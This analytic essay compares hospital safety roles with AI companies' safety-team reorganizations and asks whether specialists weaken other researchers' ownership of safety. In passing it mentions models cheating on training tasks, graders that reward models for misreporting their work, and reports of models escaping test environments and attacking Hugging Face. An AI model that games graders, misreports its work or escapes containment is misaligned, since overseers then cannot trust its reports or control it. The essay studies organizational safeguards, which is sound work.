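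In Australia, intensive care liaison nurses lead many medical emergency teams, and their job can include training ward staff, according to *Intrinsic Influences on Medical Emergency Team Call Stand‐Down Decision‐Making*. More than 95% of Australian hospitals with an intensive care unit have had a team for over ten years, so there are very few hospitals without one where ward nurses' skills could be compared.

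There is little evidence on deskilling, and most of it comes from interviews. In *A Bridge Between Cultures for Better Patient Care*, Róin, Axelsen and Bunkenborg (2025) held focus groups with 22 ward nurses at three Danish hospitals about why they called nurse-led teams and how they worked with them. Nurses can say whether they find a team helpful, but they may not know how well they would manage without it.

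Ward staff also fail to call the team when they should. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* reviewed interviews and similar studies on this problem. Staff mentioned shortages on their own wards and the team's workload, and one complained that colleagues didn't call because they thought a deteriorating patient wasn't sick enough. Because the review looked for reasons staff don't call, it can't show whether they more often rely on the team too little or too much. A researcher might likewise neither fix a doubtful grader nor report it, because the safety team looks busy and the flaw looks small.

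### The Michigan project and its English copy

The Michigan Keystone project (Pronovost et al., 2006) is the hospital example closest to line accountability. Intensive care staff took charge of preventing bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins, with support from specialists, and infections fell sharply.

English units tried to repeat this success from 2009 to 2011 in a program named Matching Michigan. Infection rates in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, but the fall followed changes across the whole health system as well as the program. Units also varied widely in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. If a unit tests fewer patients' blood, its recorded infection rate can fall even if nobody takes more care.

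The program was partly an attempt to change how staff behaved, but a fall in infections can't show how much their behavior changed. For *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* (2017), Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues spent more than 900 hours observing 19 English intensive care units and interviewed 98 people. They saw staff routinely challenge one another to prevent or correct mistakes, which is better evidence of ownership than infection rates. They did not compare units with more and fewer specialists, so their study can't show whether specialists encourage this habit or weaken it.

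### Patient safety specialists in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has required each of its organizations to appoint at least one patient safety specialist since 2020. It now has about 800, according to NHS England. Hospitals already had safety officers for medicines and for medical devices, but nobody had clear responsibility for problems outside those two areas, such as a ward's culture. The new specialists were meant to be senior people who could see the whole organization and influence its leaders.

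Martin, Pralat and colleagues (2024), in *Professionalising patient safety?*, interviewed 15 people, most of whom had helped create or oversee the specialist role nationally, and surveyed 184 specialists. Of the specialists who answered the question, 58% thought they could make a positive difference to patient safety. Martin and colleagues did not measure whether patients came to less harm, or whether other staff did more or less for safety.

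Many patient safety specialists had the title but not enough time for the work. The NHS wanted the job to be full-time, but 38% of respondents had no protected time for it. One in ten was the only specialist in the organization and had a day a week or less for the role, according to THIS Institute's *The patient safety specialist role*, a summary of the wider evaluation. One specialist wrote of being "constantly pulled to plug gaps in other areas."

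If an AI company did the same, its researchers might become less careful about safety even though the person in charge of it spent most of the week on other work.

The people who designed the role had considered that it might weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility. They wanted a focal point for accountability, but also wanted responsibility for safety to stay spread across the organization. One interviewee said that a specialist couldn't oversee every safety investigation, so hospitals had to be clear about who would do what. Some hospitals weren't clear about this even among their specialists. Most specialists had at least one colleague in the same role, and one who shared it with two others complained that their roles and time were "ill-defined."

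A follow-up survey in 2025 found some signs of improvement. THIS Institute reported that 25% of respondents were their organization's only specialist, down from 37% two years earlier. 42% counted improving safety culture among their three most time-consuming tasks, while 26% had said this of a similar task in the first survey. However, the two groups of respondents may have differed, and specialists who never found time for such work may have left.

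Specialists also had trouble getting other professionals to accept their expertise. In *New forms of expertise and their implications for the system of professions*, Martin, Pralat and colleagues (2025) found through interviews and focus groups with 71 people that organizations were often hostile to the specialists' claims. Some specialists made progress by finding ways to serve doctors' and nurses' interests as well as their own. According to THIS Institute's *New forms of expertise and what they mean for healthcare professions*, others spent their time checking that people had followed existing processes, which made little use of what the specialists knew.

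### Guardians for people who speak up

Freedom to Speak Up Guardians have the narrower job of helping staff raise concerns and making sure someone responds. The NHS began appointing them in October 2016, after an inquiry into appalling care at Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust (an organization that runs hospitals or other services). The inquiry found that managers often ignored workers' concerns and that colleagues mistreated those who spoke up.

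For *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’*, Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) interviewed 87 guardians and then spent three months in each of six trusts. National guidance had presented guardians as an additional route for concerns that had stalled in existing channels. But guardians received unexpectedly large numbers of complaints about bullying, harassment and rudeness. Many had thought they were taking a job in patient safety, and were deeply frustrated to be making up for underfunded or ineffective human resources departments.

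This is the clearest sign in the hospital research that a safety specialist ended up with other people's duties, but it doesn't show crowding out. Jones and colleagues described the complaints as unmet demand, so the responsible managers may have neglected them long before the guardians arrived. To show that guardians made managers do less, researchers would have to compare how many complaints managers resolved before and after their trust appointed a guardian.

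The effect on some colleagues was easier to see. When guardians had another job and too little time for both, the people they worked with had to cover their duties in that other job, which had nothing to do with speaking up.

Leaders' attitudes seemed to matter more than where the guardian's office was. At the trusts where the role worked best, leaders went looking for problems and used what staff told the guardian to make changes. Elsewhere, leaders sometimes showed little interest even when the guardian's office was near the chief executive's. At one trust, the guardian had six hours a week for the role. Its leaders thought a good system would produce few concerns, so they took the small number they received as a reason not to add hours, despite other evidence that the system was working poorly.

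The guardians had the same difficulty staying independent as an embedded safety team does. Leaders said they wanted someone who would represent staff robustly, but several trusts appointed people who had already worked closely with senior managers. These guardians knew whom to ask and heard things informally that an outsider would have missed. Jones and colleagues warned that loyalty could also keep such guardians from raising awkward subjects.

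### More reports and less confidence

Guardians handled 7,087 cases in the year to March 2018 and 38,158 in the year to March 2025, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026). Cases rose more than fivefold, but the number of cases doesn't measure ownership. The number of guardians grew even faster, from about 200 in 2017 to more than 1,500, so part of the increase in cases probably comes from having more people to receive and count concerns.

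Staff may also have taken concerns to a guardian that they would once have taken to their managers, which could raise the number of cases without anyone speaking up more often. The count would also miss most of the challenges that Tarrant and colleagues watched, in which one member of staff corrected another at the bedside. Jones and colleagues worried that some trusts had come to treat more cases as better and were trying to increase their numbers every quarter.

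In the NHS staff survey, however, the score for confidence in speaking up fell from 6.45 in 2024 to 6.37 in 2025, the lowest in five years. About 71% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organization would address them. A guardian can pass on a concern and press for an answer, but the managers who run the service still have to fix the problem. People who had used a guardian were more positive, and 74% of those who gave feedback said they would speak up again. But only 5,304 people gave feedback in a period with 18,113 cases, and those with bad experiences may have been less likely to reply.

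Between April and September 2025, 17% of the cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, while 42% involved inappropriate attitudes and behavior. Such behavior can also endanger patients, since a nurse who is afraid of a surgeon may not point out a mistake. But an AI company that appointed a guardian should probably expect more complaints about how managers behave than reports of technical problems such as faulty graders.

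The National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians, was due to close in June 2026 and pass its work to other national bodies and care providers. The *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape*, a 2025 report commissioned by the government, had argued that the main focus for safe care should be with those who commission and provide it. That is close to line accountability. However, the NHS is not testing how staff would manage without specialists, because its standard contract still requires guardians in 2026/27. The larger evaluation of patient safety specialists runs until 2028 and includes close observation of six NHS organizations, where researchers could also record what other staff do.

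## What happened when AI companies created, merged or dissolved safety teams

AI companies have reorganized their safety teams many times since 2023, and each change could in principle show how other researchers respond. If Musk is right that a safety department takes responsibility for safety away from everyone else, capability researchers should take more care after one closes, at least once they have relearned how. If defenders of a separate team are right, safety work that doesn't raise a model's scores should mostly stop after the closure. Supporters of line accountability would expect little change unless the company also changed who is accountable for the training.

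News coverage of these changes mostly covers who left and who now reports to whom. It seldom describes how the remaining researchers did their own work, so most cases make one of these predictions more or less plausible without testing it.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to build AI smarter than humans safely, and pledged it a share of the company's computing power. In November 2023 Sutskever helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but Altman returned within days and Sutskever lost his board seat. Both team leaders left in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike, who went to Anthropic, criticized OpenAI for neglecting safety, according to Fame Systems, an IT company.

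If Leike was right, the neglect began while OpenAI still had the team. His complaint fits two explanations. Musk's side could say that other researchers had left safety to the specialists, while defenders of a separate team could say that the specialists lacked the power to make anyone listen.

The pledge of computing power might have weakened other researchers' ownership of safety. A capability researcher who hears that the company has set aside computing power for alignment may reasonably assume that alignment is being handled, and she can't easily check whether the team ever receives it. But the team mainly worked on AI smarter than humans, so its existence would not have been a good reason to ignore a current problem such as a broken grader.

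Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

This account concerns speaking up, but it comes from one critic, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo also said he was worried about the company's changing culture before the fight over Altman, so the end of the Superalignment team can't explain everything he saw. People who want to publish research on AGI risk are also probably more often safety researchers than people who build graders.

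### Mission Alignment and AGI Readiness

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Gizmodo reported that he resigned in July, days before news that OpenAI's head of safety systems was also leaving.

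Superalignment did technical research, while Mission Alignment promoted a mission, although Gizmodo thought Mission Alignment seemed to be Superalignment's successor. A researcher with a flawed training task would hardly have expected Mission Alignment's seven members to find the flaw, so their move to other teams is almost no evidence about crowding out.

Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team. Fame Systems counted the Preparedness team as the third specialist safety team OpenAI had dissolved, though it would be the fourth if Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment all count. The total matters less than whether any of these teams did work that other researchers might otherwise have done.

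### Safety and research under one executive

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over from him. Stan (2026) reports these changes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, drawing on a story by Wired.

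Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. A critical newsletter post, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, pointed out that Glaese, the head of safety, reports to Chen, the head of research. The Columbia board objected to a similar arrangement at NASA, where the people checking the shuttle program depended on it for their budget.

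The merger could still strengthen ownership. Suppose a researcher wants to delay a training run for a week to fix some graders. If research and safety have separate heads, the head of safety can support the delay but the head of research may refuse it. If both groups report to Glaese, she can weigh the delay against the flaw and order the fix herself. Her decision will depend partly on how Chen judges her work. He can easily see whether a model came out on time, but not how many flaws she prevented, so she faces the same incentives as the employee in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

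Chen's memo also gives a reason to be careful when interpreting any later change in researchers' behavior. Suppose that 50 safety researchers used to have twelve weeks to examine each model, or 600 person-weeks of work, and now have six weeks, or 300. Capability researchers also have half as long to read the model's attempts. More flawed tasks would probably get through even if the company had not reorganized, and a critic could easily blame the merger for the effect of the shorter schedule.

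Stan notes that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead once before, less than two years earlier. The company can learn from repeating this arrangement only if it recorded how its researchers behaved the first time, and no such records seem to be public.

### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

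Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle the work, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They mostly disagree about whether specialists spread across other teams are still a team. Heidecke's job had included preparedness evaluations and he was due to leave at the end of July, so the merger and the reported breakup may well be parts of one reorganization.

Calcalist, summarizing the Financial Times before OpenAI's denial, quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." Many supporters of embedded specialists would accept that reason. Brockman also said that OpenAI's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards. According to TNW, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded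 its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) uses the same word. The company may have had both aims, though a manager who mainly wants to streamline will probably not give researchers more time to look for flaws.

TNW objected that no single team now had a complete view of safety. Splitting the work by subject might also leave some flaws without an owner. For example, a grader that gives a model full marks for misreporting its work doesn't obviously belong to any of the areas OpenAI named, which were cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. The specialist in each area could leave it to the alignment researchers, who might never see the grader. On the other hand, a cyber specialist who sits with the researchers building training tasks is more likely to come across the grader by accident than one in a separate department.

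Calcalist passes on reports of frustration and burnout among OpenAI's staff, and quotes one source on "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball." The quote is weak evidence that capability researchers were worried about safety, because the source could work in any department and the anxiety could just as well be about competition with Anthropic, which had higher annualized revenue at the time ($47 billion against OpenAI's $40 billion).

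The timing makes this case especially hard to interpret. OpenAI had just disclosed that its escaped models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. An incident like that should make researchers more careful for a while. Suppose they reported 40 flawed tasks a month before July and 50 a month afterwards. The incident alone might have raised the number to 70, and the reorganization might have lowered it by 20. Or the incident might have raised it to 45, and having specialists closer might have added another 5. The company would see 50 reports in both cases, so it couldn't tell from the total whether the reorganization had helped or done harm.

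### xAI after the departures of early 2026

By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left, five of them within the previous year, according to Nolan. They included Ba and Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team. Ba thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team. Nolan wrote that the exact reasons were unclear, but mentioned reports of tension over technical demands and the pace of product development. Musk had also just merged xAI with SpaceX.

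xAI comes closer than the other companies to a test of Musk's position, because he told the public that everyone there was responsible for safety. The former employees who described engineers putting unreviewed work into the live product gave the opposite impression. If they were right, sharing the responsibility did not lead to much checking. However, people who have left a company are more likely than those who stayed to think badly of it, and nobody has published a comparison with how the same engineers worked a year earlier.

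The departures can't have caused xAI's best-known failures, which happened earlier, while Ba, a cofounder, was in charge of safety. Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, and late that year it filled the social network X with sexual images of people who had not consented to them. These failures suggest that putting a named person in charge of safety is not enough, although Ba also had research to run, and outsiders don't know how much authority he had to delay a release.

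### Google's responsibility teams

Google has moved responsibility staff closer to its model builders and then further away. In early 2024 its Responsible Innovation team, a small group that was the company's main internal watchdog on AI ethics, lost its leader and was restructured. The team worked in the compliance office, within the global affairs division, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Some employees wondered whether Google could keep its promise of responsible AI. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

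Later that year Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Google said in *Building for our AI future* that this and related changes would create clearer responsibility and accountability at every level. Google had also moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group.

In August 2026, Google decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind into global affairs as part of a wider reorganization in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). This put the team closer to the people who handle lobbying and public policy. Some insiders worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's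 *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions a fear that the team would lose access.

Independence is a more complicated worry here than it was at NASA. The team no longer answers to the managers who want to finish the next model, which is roughly what the Columbia board recommended. But its new division has its own reasons to avoid embarrassing findings, because it has to defend Google to governments. The loss of access is easier to judge. A researcher at DeepMind who finds a flaw must now take it to another part of Google, and the responsibility staff are less likely to hear about it over lunch. (DeepMind lists several safety groups, and its technical alignment researchers may not have been part of the move.)

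DeepMind moved responsibility staff closer to its researchers in 2024 and farther away in 2026, which is part of what an experimenter would do. To take an invented example, if the researchers had caught 70% of their own flawed tasks before the first move, 80% while the responsibility staff were nearby and 70% after they left, that would be decent evidence that having specialists close by increases ownership. A fall while the staff were nearby, followed by a recovery, would support Musk's view. Even real figures like these would be hard to interpret, because the team that left in 2026 may not be the group that arrived in 2024, and the models and staff changed a great deal in between.

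DeepMind's leadership had also just changed. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the wider changes on August 5 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fortune (2026) linked the shake-up to stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout, and called it a gamble that might restore Google's momentum or worsen internal tensions. If a researcher cut corners that autumn, the cause might have been the responsibility team's departure or pressure from a new manager to work faster.

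Meta dispersed its responsible AI team in 2023. That change also doesn't show whether the people who had worked alongside the specialists then did more or less safety work.

### A resignation from pretraining

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 offers rare evidence of what a capability researcher thought. Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post had 159 million views.

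Coxon is a counterexample to the claim that working beside a safety team makes capability researchers indifferent. Both of his employers had safety specialists, and he still cared enough to give up his job and criticize both companies in public. But a researcher can worry a great deal about superintelligence without reading models' attempts at her tasks. The crowding-out argument is about how much time researchers spend on the safety of their own work, and Coxon's post doesn't show how much he had spent.

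One resignation also can't show how common Coxon's attitude is. Suppose that AI companies employ 1,000 capability researchers, and that each one who feels strongly responsible for safety has a 2% chance of resigning publicly in a given year. If only 50 of them feel that way, the chance of at least one such resignation is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If 500 do, it is nearly 100%. Seeing at least one resignation therefore raises the odds that the number is 500 rather than 50 by a factor of only about 1.6. Coxon's post shows that at least one capability researcher cares about safety, but few people doubted that.

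He had also worked at an unusual company. People who thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety founded Anthropic, and Newton writes that its sense of doom attracts talented people and occasionally drives them away. An Anthropic researcher is therefore more likely than most to resign over safety, whatever effect the safety team has on its colleagues. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works there.)

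The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may matter as much for safety ownership as the resignation. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

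In the earlier rule for when a flaw is worth fixing, q is the chance that someone else deals with it. When the head of alignment science says publicly that his field hasn't solved its main problem, a capability researcher should lower her estimate of q and do more herself. Specialists who are frank about their limits might therefore cause less crowding out than those who reassure everybody. But the researcher could also conclude that nothing she does will help, or that a warning about superintelligence has no bearing on a grader for bug fixes.

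Resignations and leaks are poor evidence of what most researchers think, since reporters mainly hear from people who are upset enough to talk. Smith and colleagues had a broader sample, but they studied product managers. We would learn more from asking a random sample of pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers which risks they consider their own than from a dozen more resignations.

### Too many changes at once

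Every one of these reorganizations coincided with something else that could have changed how carefully researchers worked.

| Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|
| OpenAI disbands Superalignment, May 2024 | Both of the team's leaders leave, six months after the failed attempt to remove Altman |
| OpenAI creates Mission Alignment, September 2024 | The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two key researchers announce on the same day that they are leaving |
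| xAI loses Ba and Wu, February 2026 | xAI has just merged with SpaceX, which is preparing to sell shares, and governments are scrutinizing Grok |
| OpenAI merges research and safety, July 2026 | Training speeds up, release cycles shorten and senior executives leave |
| OpenAI splits up Preparedness work, July 2026 | The company's models have just attacked Hugging Face, and it is preparing to sell shares |
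| Google moves its responsibility team, September 2026 | DeepMind has a new head of operations and is under pressure to catch up |

Safety staff often left at the same time as people whose jobs had nothing to do with safety. In the weeks around OpenAI's 2026 reorganization, its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy left or stepped back, as did its heads of safety and ethics. One source told Axios that people saw the departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Others would say that the company was pushing safety aside. A capability researcher who saw these departures might become less willing to report a flaw because the safety chief had gone, or because she feared losing her own job.

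Departures also change who is left to be measured. Suppose a company has 100 capability researchers, and 20 spend five hours a week on safety while the other 80 spend one. The average is 1.8 hours. If 10 of the 20 resign in protest when the company dissolves its safety team, the average among the remaining 90 researchers falls to about 1.4 hours, even though nobody who stayed has changed their habits. A rival that hires those 10 will appear to have improved its culture. Coxon worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so such sorting between companies is quite plausible.

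Cause and effect could also run in the other direction, if executives reorganize safety because they have noticed that researchers are careless. Executives may also want to release models faster and find the existing team an obstacle. They would then close the team and make everyone else hurry, so researchers would take less care even if the closure itself had no effect on them.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues could subtract the change at banks that already had a risk officer. A similar comparison for AI would need a company that kept its safety arrangements the same while facing the same competition and safety scares. OpenAI, Google and xAI all reorganized in 2026. Anthropic is the obvious alternative, but Newton reports that its models had also broken out of their test environments, and its staff were probably more worried about safety to begin with.

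These reorganizations can at best show whether it matters where safety specialists work within a company and whom they report to, because in most cases the specialists stayed at the company. OpenAI moved Mission Alignment's members to other teams and says that Preparedness still exists. Google moved its 90 people to another division. Capability researchers could therefore still assume that somebody else was looking after safety. To learn whether having specialists at all makes other researchers less careful, a company would need to go without them for long enough that everyone noticed.

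## Which arrangements hold capability researchers to account for alignment

Most of the reorganizations moved safety specialists around, but a company can also change what it expects of the people who train its models. OpenAI set out to do this on September 28, 2026, when it published guidelines for the reinforcement learning runs that train its most capable models. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, OpenAI had just paused training of its latest models after reports of AI agents behaving unexpectedly.

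### OpenAI's guidelines, step by step

The people in charge of a frontier run have to prepare a safety case before it starts or continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but OpenAI wants one earlier, while the model is still training and a flawed task is easy to fix. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

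The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it confines the model during training, and how it monitors what the model does. According to 卜, the training part includes checking the data by machine and by hand, adjusting graders, and using AI agents to find and repair flawed tasks. These checks should catch flaws like the task that lets a model look up a bug fix. But like a safety team, an agent that repairs a task without telling its designer does her work for her.

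Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and giving a separate opinion of the risk. The people running the training have to respond. Next, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

Once the run starts, it should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on that safety case. The senior leader accountable for the safety case is also accountable for the response to any incident, and both count in that leader's performance review.

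According to 卜, OpenAI was already implementing these guidelines in September and expected to keep revising them. By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit lab's staff would be able to read safety case documents from early December, so some had evidently been written by then. It is less certain that the dissent reports, individual vetoes and performance reviews were fully in place.

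### Who answers if the risk assessment is wrong

The guidelines apply line accountability to whoever leads a training run. They don't specify what a researcher who built a flawed task is accountable for. Her manager now has a reason to ask about her graders, but he has to decide for himself how to judge her work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is even less specific about people. Its section on responsibility assigns legal compliance to OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, and makes the Irish company's board responsible for overseeing the largest risks. The section mentions no research jobs. The document is a public summary for EU purposes, so OpenAI's internal rules may name individuals.

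The framework also deals with much larger harms than a cheating model usually causes, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. It does cover models that evade their developer's control, which a habit of cheating could conceivably grow into. But a researcher deciding whether to spend an afternoon on a grader is unlikely to think of cheating as a risk on that scale.

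The 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies dealt mainly with who approves a risk assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for making sure the company followed the policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic also had to argue that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

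Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the plan for a model that reached an alert threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee.

Anthropic's arrangement shows most clearly who is accountable for a wrong decision, because it names two people. If a Google council approves a bad plan, each member can blame the others, as the British bankers did. Neither arrangement makes the head of a training run accountable for the model's behavior, though either company could do that through unpublished internal rules.

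All twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 addressed accountability, by which METR meant internal or external oversight to make sure that the company carries out its policy. A company could have strong oversight of this kind even if none of its capability researchers ever had to explain a flawed task. Amazon's policy came closer to involving the people who build models, because it made the development team responsible for applying safeguards once a model crossed a critical threshold.

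The EU Code of Practice is clearer than these policies about who owns a risk, since it names the executives who run research and the managers under them. Its examples of a healthy attitude to risk include an anonymous survey showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. These could affect the researcher with the flawed task, even though formal responsibility stops at her manager. But like OpenAI's framework, the Code covers only large-scale risks.

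### Vetoes

A senior leader's power to veto a training run may do little to change how a researcher builds her tasks. Mechanize estimates that each task takes $2,400 of computing power, so training on 5,000 tasks costs $12 million. A leader is unlikely to stop a run that expensive because of one bad grader, and probably won't even know about it. A smaller power might be used more often. If any reviewer could pull a single task from the run until its designer fixed it, the designer would hear about the flaw within days and have to deal with it herself.

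Giving several people a veto can also lead each of them to rely on the others. Suppose a reviewer working alone would stop a bad safety case half the time. Three equally careful reviewers, judging independently, would stop it 1 − 0.5³, or about 88% of the time. But if each relaxes and would stop it only 20% of the time, the three together would stop it 1 − 0.8³, or about 49% of the time, which is slightly less often than one careful reviewer. OpenAI could guard against this by making each leader answer for a different part of the case. The chief scientist, for example, could answer for the training tasks.

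The three vetoes may also be less independent than they look. After OpenAI's July reorganization, safety came under a vice president who reports to the head of research, so a head of safety who wants to stop a run may have to overrule the people who decide whether she is promoted.

### Dissent reports

The dissent report makes it one person's job to object. Moriarty's beach experiment suggests that this could help, since people who had agreed to watch a stranger's radio were much more likely to notice the theft and act. Assigning the job could also make criticism safer, because whoever writes the report is doing what the company told her to do, while an employee who emails executives about a problem nobody asked her to look at may seem disloyal.

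The requirement to respond matters too. According to The Straits Times, executives at OpenAI could turn down the two employees who warned them about security, and the company at first dismissed some flaws that independent researchers had found. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports. Under the guidelines, the training team would have to answer. It could still reply that the deadline matters more, but investigators could later read that reply and ask who wrote it.

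The main weakness is the author's interests. If she works on the same run, her bonus may depend on finishing it. If she criticizes a colleague who will write the report on her run next month, both have a reason to be gentle. The company could choose the author at random from people on other runs, and credit her for finding a flaw that turns out to be real.

A researcher who writes a dissent report also has to believe that objecting won't get her fired. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October, had helped lead its safety cases program. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone who remains has to guess what is allowed. OpenAI accused the three of breaching its trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The dispute was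 about their contacts with outsiders and access to an executive's email, not dissent reports. Even so, a researcher who fears dismissal can easily write a long, thorough report that leaves out the one objection that would anger her boss.

### Embedded specialists and rotation

An embedded specialist changes a researcher's behavior mostly by being easy to ask. The danger is that the researcher comes to treat the specialist's silence as approval. If the specialist doesn't object when the researcher presents a task at a meeting, the researcher may feel that the specialist has checked it. It would help to have a rule that specialists can comment on a task but never edit it, and that only the researcher can sign it off.

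Rotation would have capability researchers work on the safety team for a while. A researcher who has spent three months reading models' attempts to cheat will recognize them when she goes back to building tasks, and know whom to call. This directly addresses the loss of skill that Musk's side of the argument predicts.

Rotating researchers through the safety team takes a lot of staff time. If every researcher in a department of 100 spent three months of every two years on the safety team, 12 or 13 of them would be away at any time. The safety team would also spend much of its time training newcomers. Rotation may improve researchers' skills without giving them more reason to use them, since they return to the same deadlines. It probably works best alongside rewards for using what they learned.

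Safety researchers could also rotate onto capability teams and build training tasks for a few months. They would learn firsthand how graders go wrong and which of their own requests capability researchers can't meet in a busy week.

### Computing power for checks

Companies usually promise computing power to their safety teams, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. Reserving some for checks that capability researchers run themselves would affect those researchers' behavior more directly. A researcher who wants to rerun a task fifty times after changing its grader may have to take computing power from work that raises her model's scores.

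Suppose the company reserves 2% of the $12 million run's computing budget, or $240,000, for checking tasks. At $100 per recheck, this pays for 2,400 rechecks, enough for nearly half of the tasks. Nobody can spend the money on anything else, and any remainder expires when the run ends, so the researcher gives up only her own time by using it.

A capability researcher who is given a reserve of computing power for fixing flaws in training might still spend all of it on flaws she already had reason to fix, such as tasks that teach the model nothing because it can cheat on them. To improve alignment, the company would have to set aside part of the reserve for problems that don't affect scores, such as graders that reward a model for misreporting its work. It would also have to deliver the computing power it promised. A manager who is short of computing power in the last week of a run will be tempted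 to borrow from the reserve, so someone other than the head of the run should control it.

### Outside assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four organizations would examine its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Outside testers usually see a finished model, but these four would see some of the training.

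Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. One of its questions is whether training gives models an incentive to undermine their developers' control. METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors had missed. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR would have access to the model's attempts at its training tasks.

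A researcher might work differently if an outside assessor could inspect her tasks. If METR picked 200 of 5,000 tasks at random, a researcher who had built 20 of them would have about a 56% chance of having at least one inspected. In practice METR will choose tasks that look suspicious, so careless researchers should have more to worry about than careful ones. But the assessors are there to judge models and monitoring systems, so unless OpenAI passes their findings on to the researchers who built the tasks, those researchers will learn nothing and have little to fear.

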